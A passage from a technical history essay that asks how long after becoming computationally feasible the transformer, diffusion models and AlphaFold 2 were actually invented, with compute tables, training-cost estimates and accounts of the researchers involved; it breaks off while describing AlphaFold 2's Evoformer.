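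The equivalence doesn't extend to the 2017 transformer. The matrix W has a fixed size, and with keys of 64 numbers it can keep at most 64 items completely separate. A standard transformer stores every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. On the dispute over credit, akmaier argues in *Five Months in Munich* that the 1991 work was a real precedent, and that the 2017 team found the combination of scaling, heads, position signals, normalisation and hardware-friendly shapes that worked on real text.

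In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation model. For each word it produced, the decoder took a new weighted average of all the encoder's states, so the encoder no longer had to compress the whole sentence into a single fixed-size vector. The model still used recurrent networks for both the encoder and the decoder, as did nearly all work on attention over the next two years.

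One exception was the "decomposable attention" model, which Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström, Dipanjan Das and Jakob Uszkoreit built at Google in 2016 to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It matches the words of the two sentences using attention, without recurrence. It set a new record on the standard test with almost ten times fewer weights than earlier systems, even though its basic version ignored word order. Uszkoreit suspected that attention alone could do more, but the experiments had used only short texts, and his co-authors did not want to take them further. His father, a language researcher, was also sceptical.

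Google had little reason to take risks. Its text systems were already among the best, and many researchers there took the view "If it ain't broke, don't fix it", according to Advisor Perspectives' *AI superstars that Google lost* (2023). Illia Polosukhin was preparing to leave the company and was more willing than most to take risks. Ashish Vaswani wanted a big project. Shazeer joined after overhearing colleagues in a hallway discuss replacing LSTMs with attention, and then proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position signals.

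The team reached the final design largely by removing things. At a panel that NVIDIA hosted in 2024, Llion Jones recalled that when they deleted pieces of the model to see how much worse it would get, "to our surprise it started getting better". Branwen's essay *You Could've Invented Transformers* also attributes the design to a huge amount of trial and error. The essay imagines deriving the transformer step by step, and the hardest step is arriving at queries, keys and values.

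People recalling a success may overstate their own boldness, but these recollections fit the published record. By 2016, the hardest conceptual step had already been published in work on both translation and sentence comparison. Researchers still had to try the idea without the recurrent network, which most people assumed was necessary, and run enough experiments to make it work.

### What the cost table shows

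Vaswani and colleagues tested two sizes of transformer on translation from English into German and French. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GNMT was Google's LSTM translator, MoE was an LSTM system with specialised sub-networks, and ConvS2S was a convolutional system from Facebook. An ensemble combines several separately trained networks.

| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
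|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

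The base Transformer scored higher than every rival compared here on English-to-German translation, with a fraction of the training compute, but lower than all of them on English-to-French. The large Transformer scored highest on both, if its reported French BLEU score of 41.8 is correct. "Attention Is All You Need" gives that score as 41.0 in one place in its discussion, which would put the large model below both ensembles.

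Sanderson and colleagues estimate the transformer's speedup at 20 to 50 times, mostly by comparing transformers with ensembles. (They also mistakenly list the ConvS2S ensemble's training compute for German as its figure for French.) A sceptical reader who reworked the table in 2021 got estimates ranging from no speedup to more than 300 times. Measured by BLEU divided by compute, the small transformer is about 6 to 40 times better than the older systems, and the large one is only 1 to 6 times better. But this measure ignores diminishing returns, so the small transformer also scores six times higher than the large one. Estimating the returns to extra compute instead gives a speedup of about 5 times for German and 100 to 300 times for French. However, that method compares enlarging a transformer with combining older systems into ensembles, which is an inefficient way to use compute.

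Comparing only single models gives a more cautious estimate. The base transformer beat MoE on German with a sixth of the compute, and the large transformer beat it on French with a fifth. MoE would have needed still more compute to catch up, so the gain was at least sixfold on German and fivefold on French. The full gain is unknown because nobody trained the older systems far enough to measure it.

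The compute figures in the table are also estimates of machine time. The team multiplied training hours by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each GPU. A design that leaves a chip waiting for data therefore gets a high figure even if it does little arithmetic. The figures are a fair measure of what a laboratory pays, but they don't separate the quality of a design from how well it suits the chip.

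### The feasibility date

The base model trained for 12 hours on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs, for which Vaswani and colleagues assumed 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s each:

43,200 seconds × 8 × 9.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That speed is close to the chip's rated maximum, so the result is nearer to what the machines could have done than to what they did. The rule of thumb from the first section gives a count of the actual operations. The base model has 65 million weights, and its 100,000 steps each covered about 25,000 word fragments in each language:

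6 × 6.5 × 10⁷ × 2.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is 30% of the first figure, and the feasibility dates happen to assume the same 30% utilisation. Applying that 30% to the published compute figure would count the idle time twice.

| Model | Operations, by the rule of thumb | Eight GPUs of 2010 | Same GPUs, using the published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 65 million weights | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3 days | 10 days |
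| Large, 213 million weights | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 29 days | 69 days |

A slower card from early 2010, at about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, would raise the training time from 10 days to 12. The feasibility date is still about 2010 under any of these figures. A hundred desktop processors from 2005 might have trained the base model in 25 days, but synchronizing them would have been a difficult engineering project.

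Memory is a tighter limit than speed. During training, each weight takes about 16 bytes, including its gradient and the optimiser's records. That comes to 1 GB for the base model, which fits on a 3 GB graphics card from 2010 if each batch is processed in small portions. The large model needs 3.4 GB for these alone, so training it would have required splitting it across cards.

Finding the design took more than one training run. The paper lists 18 variants of the base model, which differ in details such as the number of heads and layers. Those runs plus the two main ones would have occupied eight 2010 cards for about three months. The unpublished search was larger, since one team member tested "countless" variants. If it used a hundred times the compute of the base run, it would have taken those eight cards about ten months, or eighty cards one month. A well-funded group could have paid for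 that, but each experiment would have taken six times as long as in 2017, making trial and error much harder.

Training data was probably not the obstacle. The English-German set has 4.5 million sentence pairs and the English-French set has 36 million, and the largest single part of the French data had been public since 2009. But there was no demand for such a model in 2010, when machine translation meant phrase-based systems, which combined stored fragments.

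The transformer also uses several components that did not exist in 2010: the Adam optimiser (2014), residual connections (2015), byte-pair encoding (2016) and layer normalisation (2016). These ideas needed little compute, and the previous sections date the compute for two of them to 2010 or earlier. A researcher in 2010 would have had to invent most of them. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent and batches of more than 128, so the lack of Adam alone could have made the project fail. A shallow version might still have worked, since using two layers instead of six lowered the base model's score on a development test only from 25.8 to 23.7.

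The transformer therefore came seven years after it became feasible, just under three years after attention appeared in translation, and about one year after the last of its components. Only the first lag exceeds the five-year mark, and for most of that time the transformer still lacked other ideas it depended on, which also came later than the compute they needed.

### Would it have paid off in 2010?

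A researcher who built a transformer in 2010 might have dropped it if transformers beat LSTMs only at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues expect that they do, because the overhead of attention outweighs its benefits in small models. They cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the question on ordinary web text. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, searched for good learning rates for each family in the same way, and recorded the lowest loss that each reached for a given amount of compute. From every loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. The remaining loss falls along a power law:

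remaining loss = a × compute^(−b)

The value of b is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so the gap widens as compute grows. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, which is a weak result, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

A modern transformer contains improvements that nobody had in 2017, so the better comparison for this history is the study's "Retro" version, which undoes four of them. Its curve has b = 0.089. The published fits for that version and the LSTM imply these gains:

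| Compute used by the LSTM | Approximate gain of a 2017-style transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 13 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 22 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 40 |

Rounding in the fits makes each figure uncertain by perhaps a third. The lower rows also extrapolate beyond the study's data, since its largest transformer used only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Eight GPUs of 2010 could do 10¹⁸ FLOP in three days. On these numbers, a transformer would have matched a three-day LSTM run in a little over three hours. Even at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one 2005 desktop could do in a month, there is no sign that the LSTM was ahead. This is strong evidence against the idea that the transformer needed bigger machines to show an advantage.

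The LSTM in this test was weak in some respects. It had a single layer, although a two-layer version did worse at every size. Its training passed gradients back over only 32 word fragments, while the transformer worked on all 128 in each passage. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and admit that better settings could narrow the gap or even change its slope. On the other hand, passages of 128 fragments leave a transformer little use for its direct links between distant words, and counting FLOP leaves out the time an LSTM wastes on a GPU.

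A more serious problem with using the experiment as historical evidence is that its LSTM had no attention, whereas Google's 2016 translator combined the two. The experiment therefore measures the whole improvement from plain recurrent networks to the transformer, part of which had already come in 2014 with the addition of attention.

### Branwen and Christiano on a world without it

In 2021 the writer Gwern Branwen and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued about what would have happened if nobody had invented the transformer. Christiano had not counted it as a case of one idea transforming the field, because the measured improvement was not that big.

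Branwen objected that the slope mattered more than the improvement at any one size. Almost nobody had trained a recurrent language model with more than 100 million weights, and published curves showed them levelling off around there. In the speech study that Sanderson and colleagues would later cite, transformers were already twice as efficient over the range tested and improved faster. Both readings can be right if the curves cross at a small size. Without the transformer, Branwen argued, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, found the results disappointing, and stopped. Researchers would have continued with small recurrent models, and no method could have used the growing stock of compute. As evidence, Branwen pointed out that no recurrent network had scaled as well.

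Christiano replied that nobody can observe a counterfactual by looking at the actual world. The outcome depends on what other researchers would have done with their time and on exactly what is missing. By 2017 attention was already popular in combination with LSTMs, so anyone imagining a world without transformers has to explain why attention never caught on there, or why nobody thought of applying it within a single text. Christiano accepted that transformers were a big deal but thought Branwen had made a bad guess about what would have happened without them.

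The evidence from 2016 and 2017 favors Christiano's view. Once the transformer existed, people had little reason to improve its rivals, so the lack of a scalable recurrent network by 2021 is little evidence of what they would have built without it. Several groups were already trying to reduce sequential computation. Vaswani and colleagues list three convolutional designs with that aim, including ConvS2S, which came out only a month before the transformer. James Bradbury and colleagues had also published a "quasi-recurrent" network in November 2016 that did most of its computation in parallel. Shazeer seems to agree that the transformer was replaceable, though by something less convenient. At the NVIDIA panel he compared recurrent networks to the steam engine, which could have powered the industrial revolution but "would just have been a pain".

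### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Later work on recurrent networks provides a more direct test. In *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), Leo Feng and colleagues took the LSTM and made its gates depend on the current word only, instead of also on the previous output. Each step then has the form

new state = a × old state + b

where the network can compute every a and b in advance. Two such steps combine into one of the same form:

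a₂(a₁ × state + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁) × state + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. A sequence of 512 words takes about nine rounds of merging instead of 512 steps in a row. Computer scientists had known this trick, the parallel scan, since the 1980s. The simplified networks trained far faster than ordinary LSTMs on long sequences and came close to transformers on small tests, including one on the text of Shakespeare, but those tests were too small to show how well the networks would scale.

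Making recurrence parallel isn't enough by itself. *Linear Transformers Are Faster After All* describes rebuilding GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with linear transformer layers, which amount to fast weight programmers. Trained for a day on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, the rebuilt model learned significantly worse than the original, and training became less stable as the texts grew longer. Researchers without the transformer could have tried this obvious substitute and given up on it.

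The strongest evidence against Branwen's pessimism comes from xLSTM, a redesign by Sepp Hochreiter's group. Its parallel version gives the fast weight matrix an LSTM's gates:

new W = forget gate × old W + input gate × v kᵀ

In 2025 Maximilian Beck and colleagues compared xLSTM models with transformers at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion weights, training them on up to 2 trillion word fragments. The xLSTM models reached a lower loss for the same training compute. One of the colleagues, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM and has an interest in its revival, but the largest models tested were seventy times the size at which recurrent models were supposed to stall.

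So the limit that Branwen described applies to the classical LSTM, but not to all recurrent networks. The fast weights in xLSTM date from 1991 and the forget gate from about 2000. Its designers also drew on residual connections, modern normalisation and years of experience with large transformers, which a field without the transformer would have lacked. That field might have needed several more years to develop a network that scaled as well, although it would have had the compute to train one throughout.

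## Diffusion models (2015 to 2020)

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Image generators such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion work this way, as does part of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in March 2015, but the photographs it generated were poor, and it did not produce excellent ones until June 2020. Eight graphics chips from 2015 could have trained the 2020 model in about three days.

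### Adding noise and removing it

Training begins by spoiling real images. Each pixel is a number between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and a computer changes it in 1,000 small steps:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) × xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ × random number

Here xₜ is the pixel after t steps, and the random number comes from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. The small number βₜ sets how much noise the step adds. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, raised it evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Adding bell-curve noise many times gives bell-curve noise again, so the first t steps collapse into one formula:

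xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

The original pixel is x₀, ε is a single random number, and aₜ is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps so far. By step 1,000, aₜ has fallen to about 0.00004, so almost nothing of the image remains.

A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number and has to guess the noise. The simplified training loss is the squared error:

loss = average of (ε − guess)²

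where the average runs over images, steps and random noise.

Take a light grey pixel of 0.5 at step 207, where aₜ is 0.64. If ε happens to be −1, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. Suppose the network guesses −0.9. The loss for this pixel is 0.01, and the guess implies an original value of (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.425, fairly close to 0.5. (No network could guess that well from one pixel. It relies on the surrounding ones.)

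To generate a new image, the computer starts from pure noise and works backwards:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − aₜ) × guess) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ × new random number

For the grey pixel, the first term changes the value from −0.2 to about −0.194. The second adds new noise with a typical size of 0.065, and the network then makes another prediction. The steps have to be small because the reverse of a bell-curve step is also a bell-curve step only when the step is small, a mathematical result from 1949.

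Each training image needs only one pass through the network, because a one-line formula directly computes the noisy version of the image at any step. Generating an image takes 1,000 passes.

### Two lines of work

Sohl-Dickstein was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with a side interest in the physics of systems out of equilibrium. A drop of ink in water spreads from a complicated blob into a uniform pale blue, and if the steps are small enough, the process can in principle run in reverse. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues used this idea to model images. They already used 1,000 steps for most of their image sets, and released their code.

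They trained the network to maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to real images. On the MNIST digits, their model scored 317 bits on an estimate of the likelihood, against 325 for a generative adversarial network, then a new rival method. When trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the model produced vague images. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), Sohl-Dickstein recalled squinting at a coloured blob and deciding that it looked like a truck.

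The other line began in 2005 with Aapo Hyvärinen's score matching, a way to fit probability models that are hard to normalise. A flexible model gives every possible image x a positive number f(x). To turn these into probabilities p(x), one has to divide by their total Z, which nobody can compute for images. But

log p(x) = log f(x) − log Z

and Z is the same for every image, so it drops out of the slope of log p with respect to the pixels. This slope is the score. It gives the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable.

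Hyvärinen's training formula needs a separate derivative for every input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Pascal Vincent removed the need for these derivatives in 2011. If a computer adds noise σε to each image and a network learns to predict −ε/σ, it learns the score of the noisy images. Estimating the score is therefore the same task as predicting the noise. For the grey pixel above, the target is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is positive because brightening the pixel brings it closer to the original.

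Eight more years passed before anyone generated convincing photographs this way. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon explain the difficulty in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019). To generate an image from scores, a computer starts from a random point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the score, plus some noise. A network trained on nearly clean images gives useless scores at that starting point, because its training data included nothing like it. Song and Ermon trained one network on ten noise levels and generated images by working down from the highest. When they used only the lowest level, the method failed to produce reasonable images.

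As Song and Ermon note, other researchers had already trained denoising networks with varying noise levels, in one case in 2014, but they wanted better features for classification and did not generate images.

Song told Quanta Magazine that in 2019 he "was not aware of diffusion models at all", although he was a doctoral student at Stanford, where Sohl-Dickstein had developed them. Song learned of the connection after publishing his paper, when Sohl-Dickstein emailed him. Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues did know of score matching, but their 2015 paper cites Hyvärinen only in a long list of other techniques for fitting models. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, who had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley and knew neither Song nor Sohl-Dickstein, saw that Song's work could improve the 2015 method.

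The two lines then merged quickly. Song and Sohl-Dickstein worked together on a common treatment, *Score-Based Generative Modeling Through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2021). *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods as the same recipe with different prediction targets. *Diffusion models* (Wojtowytsch, 2026) dates the theoretical foundations to the 1980s, before either method existed.

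### What changed in 2020

Ho and colleagues kept the 1,000 steps and replaced the network. The 2015 network averaged the image at several scales and, for CIFAR-10, also had a path of fully connected layers. The new network was a U-Net, which shrinks the image through several resolutions and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. It contained residual blocks and self-attention, and used the transformer's position signals to indicate the current step.

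In the 2015 model, the network predicted the average and the spread of the slightly less noisy image. "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" (2020) trained the network to predict only the noise and set the spread by a fixed schedule.

The third change was to the weighting of the loss. The likelihood bound multiplies the squared error at each step by

βₜ / (2 × (1 − βₜ) × (1 − aₜ))

when the fixed spread equals βₜ. This weight is about 0.27 at step 2 and 0.006 at step 207, so an error at step 2 counts 46 times as much. Yet the noise at step 2 typically changes a pixel by only about 2 brightness levels out of 255, which nobody can see. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and counted all steps equally, which let the network concentrate on the harder steps that determine what the picture shows.

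They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through a trained classifier and compares the statistics of its internal signals, with lower scores being better. Their tests on CIFAR-10 separate some of the changes:

| Training method, all with the 2020 network | FID |
|---|---|
| Predict the less noisy image, likelihood bound, learned spread | 23.69 |
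| Predict the less noisy image, likelihood bound, fixed spread | 13.22 |
| Predict the noise, likelihood bound, fixed spread | 13.51 |
| Predict the noise, equal weights, fixed spread | 3.17 |

Predicting the noise made almost no difference on its own, but it allowed stable training with every noise level weighted equally. Training with equal weights was unstable when the network predicted the less noisy image instead.

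The first row is closest to the 2015 method, and its FID of 23.69 was already respectable, since SNGAN, a leading adversarial network of 2018, had scored 21.7. The new network must therefore account for much of the progress since the coloured blobs, though nobody reported a FID for the 2015 model. The likelihood figures also support this conclusion. Ho and colleagues list the original model at 5.40 bits per pixel value, where lower is better, and their own at 3.70 when they trained it on the likelihood bound.

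The new loss wasn't sufficient either. Song and Ermon had used an equivalent weighting in 2019, with a different network and a hand-tuned way of generating images, and scored 25.32. The old loss with the new network gave about 24, while the new loss and new network together gave 3.17. The comparison is loose because the 2019 model also trained on a quarter as many images, but it suggests that no single missing part held diffusion back.

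Learning the spread proved less harmful than the first two rows suggest. Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal brought it back with a different formula in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021). *DiffusionShield* (2023), a watermarking paper, describes this as their main change, intended to speed up sampling and improve likelihoods. Song and Sohl-Dickstein reached an FID of 2.20 with several improvements to the network, so network design still mattered after the loss was settled.

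The FID score of 3.17 slightly overstates the model's quality. Ho and colleagues trained the final model once and reported its best score during training, measured against the training images, as was standard. Measured against the test images, the score was 5.24 (lower is better).

### The feasibility date

The CIFAR-10 model trained for 800,000 steps of 128 images, or 102 million images in all. Adding up the multiplications in its layers gives roughly 6.2 billion multiply-adds per image. With the same factors of 2 and 3 as for the residual networks,

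6.2 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.02 × 10⁸ ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Ho and colleagues needed 10.6 hours on a TPU v3-8, a machine with eight cores on four chips. At peak speed it could have done five times as many operations in that time, so it ran at about 20% of its peak. Assuming the same 20% for their models of larger images gives estimates for those too:

| Model | Training FLOP | Eight GPUs of 2010 | Eight GPUs of 2015 |
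|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 12 days | 3 days |
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 10 weeks | 18 days |
| Bedrooms, 256 × 256 pixels | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 11 months | 12 weeks |

The CIFAR-10 result therefore became feasible in about 2010, ten years before it was achieved. But few people were trying to generate photographs with deep networks in 2010, and the method wasn't published until 2015, so the delay that needs explaining is the five years after that.

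The compute needed for development does not explain the delay. A search using a hundred times the compute of the final run would have taken about a month on eighty 2015 GPUs. Ho and colleagues tried only four values of one setting and three types of noise schedule, and left several other settings at their initial values. Song and Ermon trained their CIFAR-10 model on two GPUs.

Rival methods used far more compute. BigGAN, an adversarial network that Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2018, trained on 128 to 512 TPU v3 cores, usually for one to two days. Running 128 cores for one day is 36 times the machine time of the CIFAR-10 diffusion model. The field therefore had enough compute to run diffusion experiments many times over, although the ratio does not measure relative efficiency, because BigGAN made larger and more varied images. Access to compute was also uneven. Ho's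 group was at a university and got its TPUs through a Google programme for researchers.

### Testing the explanations for the gap

Slow sampling made diffusion unattractive and may have discouraged people from trying it, but it did not prevent the breakthrough. A diffusion model needed 1,000 passes to make an image, while an adversarial network needs one. A researcher in 2015 could still have generated enough images to see the quality. Computing FID takes 50,000 samples, which eight GPUs of 2015 could have generated in about half a day, or a sixth of the training time. Ho and colleagues had no faster sampler either. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Jiaming Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020), which sped up generation by 10 to 50 times without changing the training, came out four months after their result.

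Missing network parts better explain the first two years of the delay. The 2015 paper came out two months before the U-Net and nine months before residual connections. But by 2017, the image model PixelCNN++ had combined the two in the design that Ho and colleagues later adapted. They added group normalisation, which dates from 2018, only to simplify the program. They also used self-attention, which was available from 2017, but did not test how much it contributed. A researcher could have assembled something close to the 2020 network by late 2017, so missing parts do not explain the remaining delay of nearly three years.

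Weak early samples and the choice of metric probably explain some of the remaining delay. Anyone who judged diffusion by likelihood, as its inventors did, would have had reason to reject the change that made it work. Dropping the weights from the training loss made likelihood slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension, but improved FID, a measure of sample quality, from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better). Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the information their model needed to reproduce an image exactly described details too small to see. Ho deliberately aimed for sample quality rather than likelihood, and told Quanta Magazine that he needed great-looking samples to get the community's attention.

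Attention was on adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). One network turns random numbers into images, a second tries to tell those images from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. They were hard to train and sometimes produced only a narrow range of images, such as only dogs after training on many animals. But their images were the best available, and they kept improving. On CIFAR-10, FID fell from 36.4 for a leading 2017 design to 3.26 for StyleGAN2 with a new training method in June 2020, the same month as the diffusion result.

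Working on adversarial networks was a reasonable choice. On one measure of image quality, the 2020 diffusion models narrowly beat the best adversarial network on CIFAR-10 when neither used class labels, but lost to a version of it that did. They were well behind on larger photographs, scoring 7.89 against StyleGAN2's 3.86 for churches and 19.75 against 6.93 for cats (lower is better). Quanta Magazine is therefore too generous in describing them as matching or beating all competitors on this measure.

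Some work on diffusion continued in the meantime. Sohl-Dickstein was still lecturing on the method in March 2017, according to his slides for *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2017), and other groups published related ways of learning to turn noise into images step by step that year. But he also co-authored a 2020 paper on getting better samples from adversarial networks. Because the method's inventor was dividing his time and the people working on score matching were unaware of diffusion, few researchers were in a position to combine the two methods.

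### Where compute did matter

In 2021 Ho, Tim Salimans and other researchers showed how to steer a diffusion model with information from a language model. Systems that use this method to generate images from written descriptions are a different case, because they need much larger training runs to learn how words correspond to an enormous variety of objects and styles.

The developers of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, reported using about 150,000 hours on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. At 30% of peak speed, that is 5 × 10²² FLOP, about 13,000 times the CIFAR-10 run. A thousand 2015 GPUs would have needed almost eleven months to do the same training. Compute would therefore have been a barrier to this result in 2015 even if someone had found the right loss and network immediately.

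The compute needed to train a text-to-image model has since fallen sharply. In *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), Vikash Sehwag and colleagues trained one with 1.16 billion weights for $1,890, in 2.6 days on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They reduced the computation in each step by hiding most of each image from the main network during much of the training. If the GPUs ran at 30% of peak speed, the run used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the Stable Diffusion figure. A hundred GPUs from 2015 could have done it in about five weeks.

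The model's training set of 37 million images included synthetic ones from earlier generators, and the model used an image compressor and a text-reading network that other groups had already trained. The $1,890 figure excludes the cost of making all of these, so it does not show that such a model was feasible in 2015.

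## AlphaFold 2 (2020)

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The London company DeepMind entered it in a blind contest in 2020, where its typical error was about a third of the next best entry's. AlphaFold 2's final training run took roughly 600 times as much compute as training the CIFAR-10 diffusion model of the same year, so any lag behind the available compute is shorter than in the earlier cases.

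### The task and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. A cell assembles the chain in the order its DNA specifies, and the chain then folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order is cheap, but measuring the shape often means growing a crystal of the protein and exposing it to X-rays. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, says measuring a shape usually takes about a year of work and $100,000 (Machine Learning Street Talk interview, *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left*, 2026). Experimenters deposit their results in the public Protein Data Bank, which held about 140,000 structures when the team built AlphaFold 2.

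The contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), has run every two years since 1994. Groups receive the sequences of about a hundred proteins whose shapes experimenters have just measured but not yet published, so nobody can tune a method to the answers. The judges lay each prediction over the true structure and find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The main score is the average of the four:

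GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If half the amino acids are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å and all of them within 4 Å, the score is (50 + 80 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 82.5. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi explains in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that a score between 70 and 90 means the overall arrangement is right, and a score above 90 means the fine details are right too. He had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s.

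Progress at CASP almost stopped for ten years and resumed with the contests of 2014 and 2016. DeepMind's first system, AlphaFold 1, won in 2018. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi called its advance roughly "two CASPs in one". On the hardest proteins, no model had scored much above 40 before 2018, and AlphaFold 1 reached nearly 60, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. AlphaFold 2's median on that group was 87. The newsletter's figure for AlphaFold 2, 92.4, is the median for all proteins, so comparing it with the earlier scores exaggerates the improvement. Jumper puts the difference between the two systems at about 30 points.

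The gap to the other entrants in 2020 was also very large:

| CASP, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error of the backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Summed z-scores | 244.0 | 90.8 |

The errors are from *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) and exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. A z-score is the number of standard deviations an entry is above the average entry. *Before and after AlphaFold2* (Bertoline, Lima and colleagues, 2023) gives the summed z-scores for both contests. The winning margin was much smaller in 2018, when the winner scored 68.3 on the harder proteins and the runner-up scored 48.2.

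CASP is a small sample, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the network on structures added to the Protein Data Bank after the training data cutoff. On 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training set, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å.

### Positions that mutate together

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. Related proteins in humans, yeast and bacteria usually keep nearly the same shape while their sequences drift apart. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, and one carries a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 12 makes the two repel, and the protein may stop working unless position 80 changes as well. The two positions therefore tend to change together as the protein evolves. If a biologist lines up the sequences of hundreds of related proteins, positions that vary together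 are likely to be close in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

Danièle Altschuh and colleagues noticed this pattern in the coat proteins of plant viruses in 1987, and by 1994 several groups were using it to predict contacts. The predictions were poor, partly because correlation spreads. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together without touching. Subtracting the indirect part solves the problem:

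direct(A, C) = (r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, B and C also have 0.6, and A and C have 0.36, the direct link between A and C is zero. With 20 kinds of amino acid, each pair of positions needs a table of about 400 numbers instead of one correlation. A protein of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs, or about two million numbers, and estimating them takes a great many related sequences. Martin Weigt and colleagues published a practical method in 2009, and in 2011 Debora Marks, Chris Sander and colleagues used the idea to compute whole folds.

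AlphaFold 1 treated these statistics as an image. It used other researchers' image-recognition network to turn a grid of correlations into a grid of predicted distances, and a separate program then adjusted the protein chain until it fitted those distances. When AlphaFold 2 appeared, the biological insight was more than thirty years old, and the statistics that made it reliable were about ten years old.

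### From aligned sequences to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for relatives of the protein and lining up their sequences. It keeps two arrays of numbers. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The other, the pair array, has an entry for every pair of positions and comes to describe how they lie relative to each other. (If the search finds relatives with known shapes, the network can use those too.)

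A stack of 48 blocks, which the team named the Evoformer, refines both arrays. Each block applies attention, the transformer's central operation, along the rows and columns of the sequence array, and the pair array influences which positions attend to each other. The block then passes information the other way:

pair(i, j) ← pair(i, j) + Σₛ a(s, i) × b(s, j)

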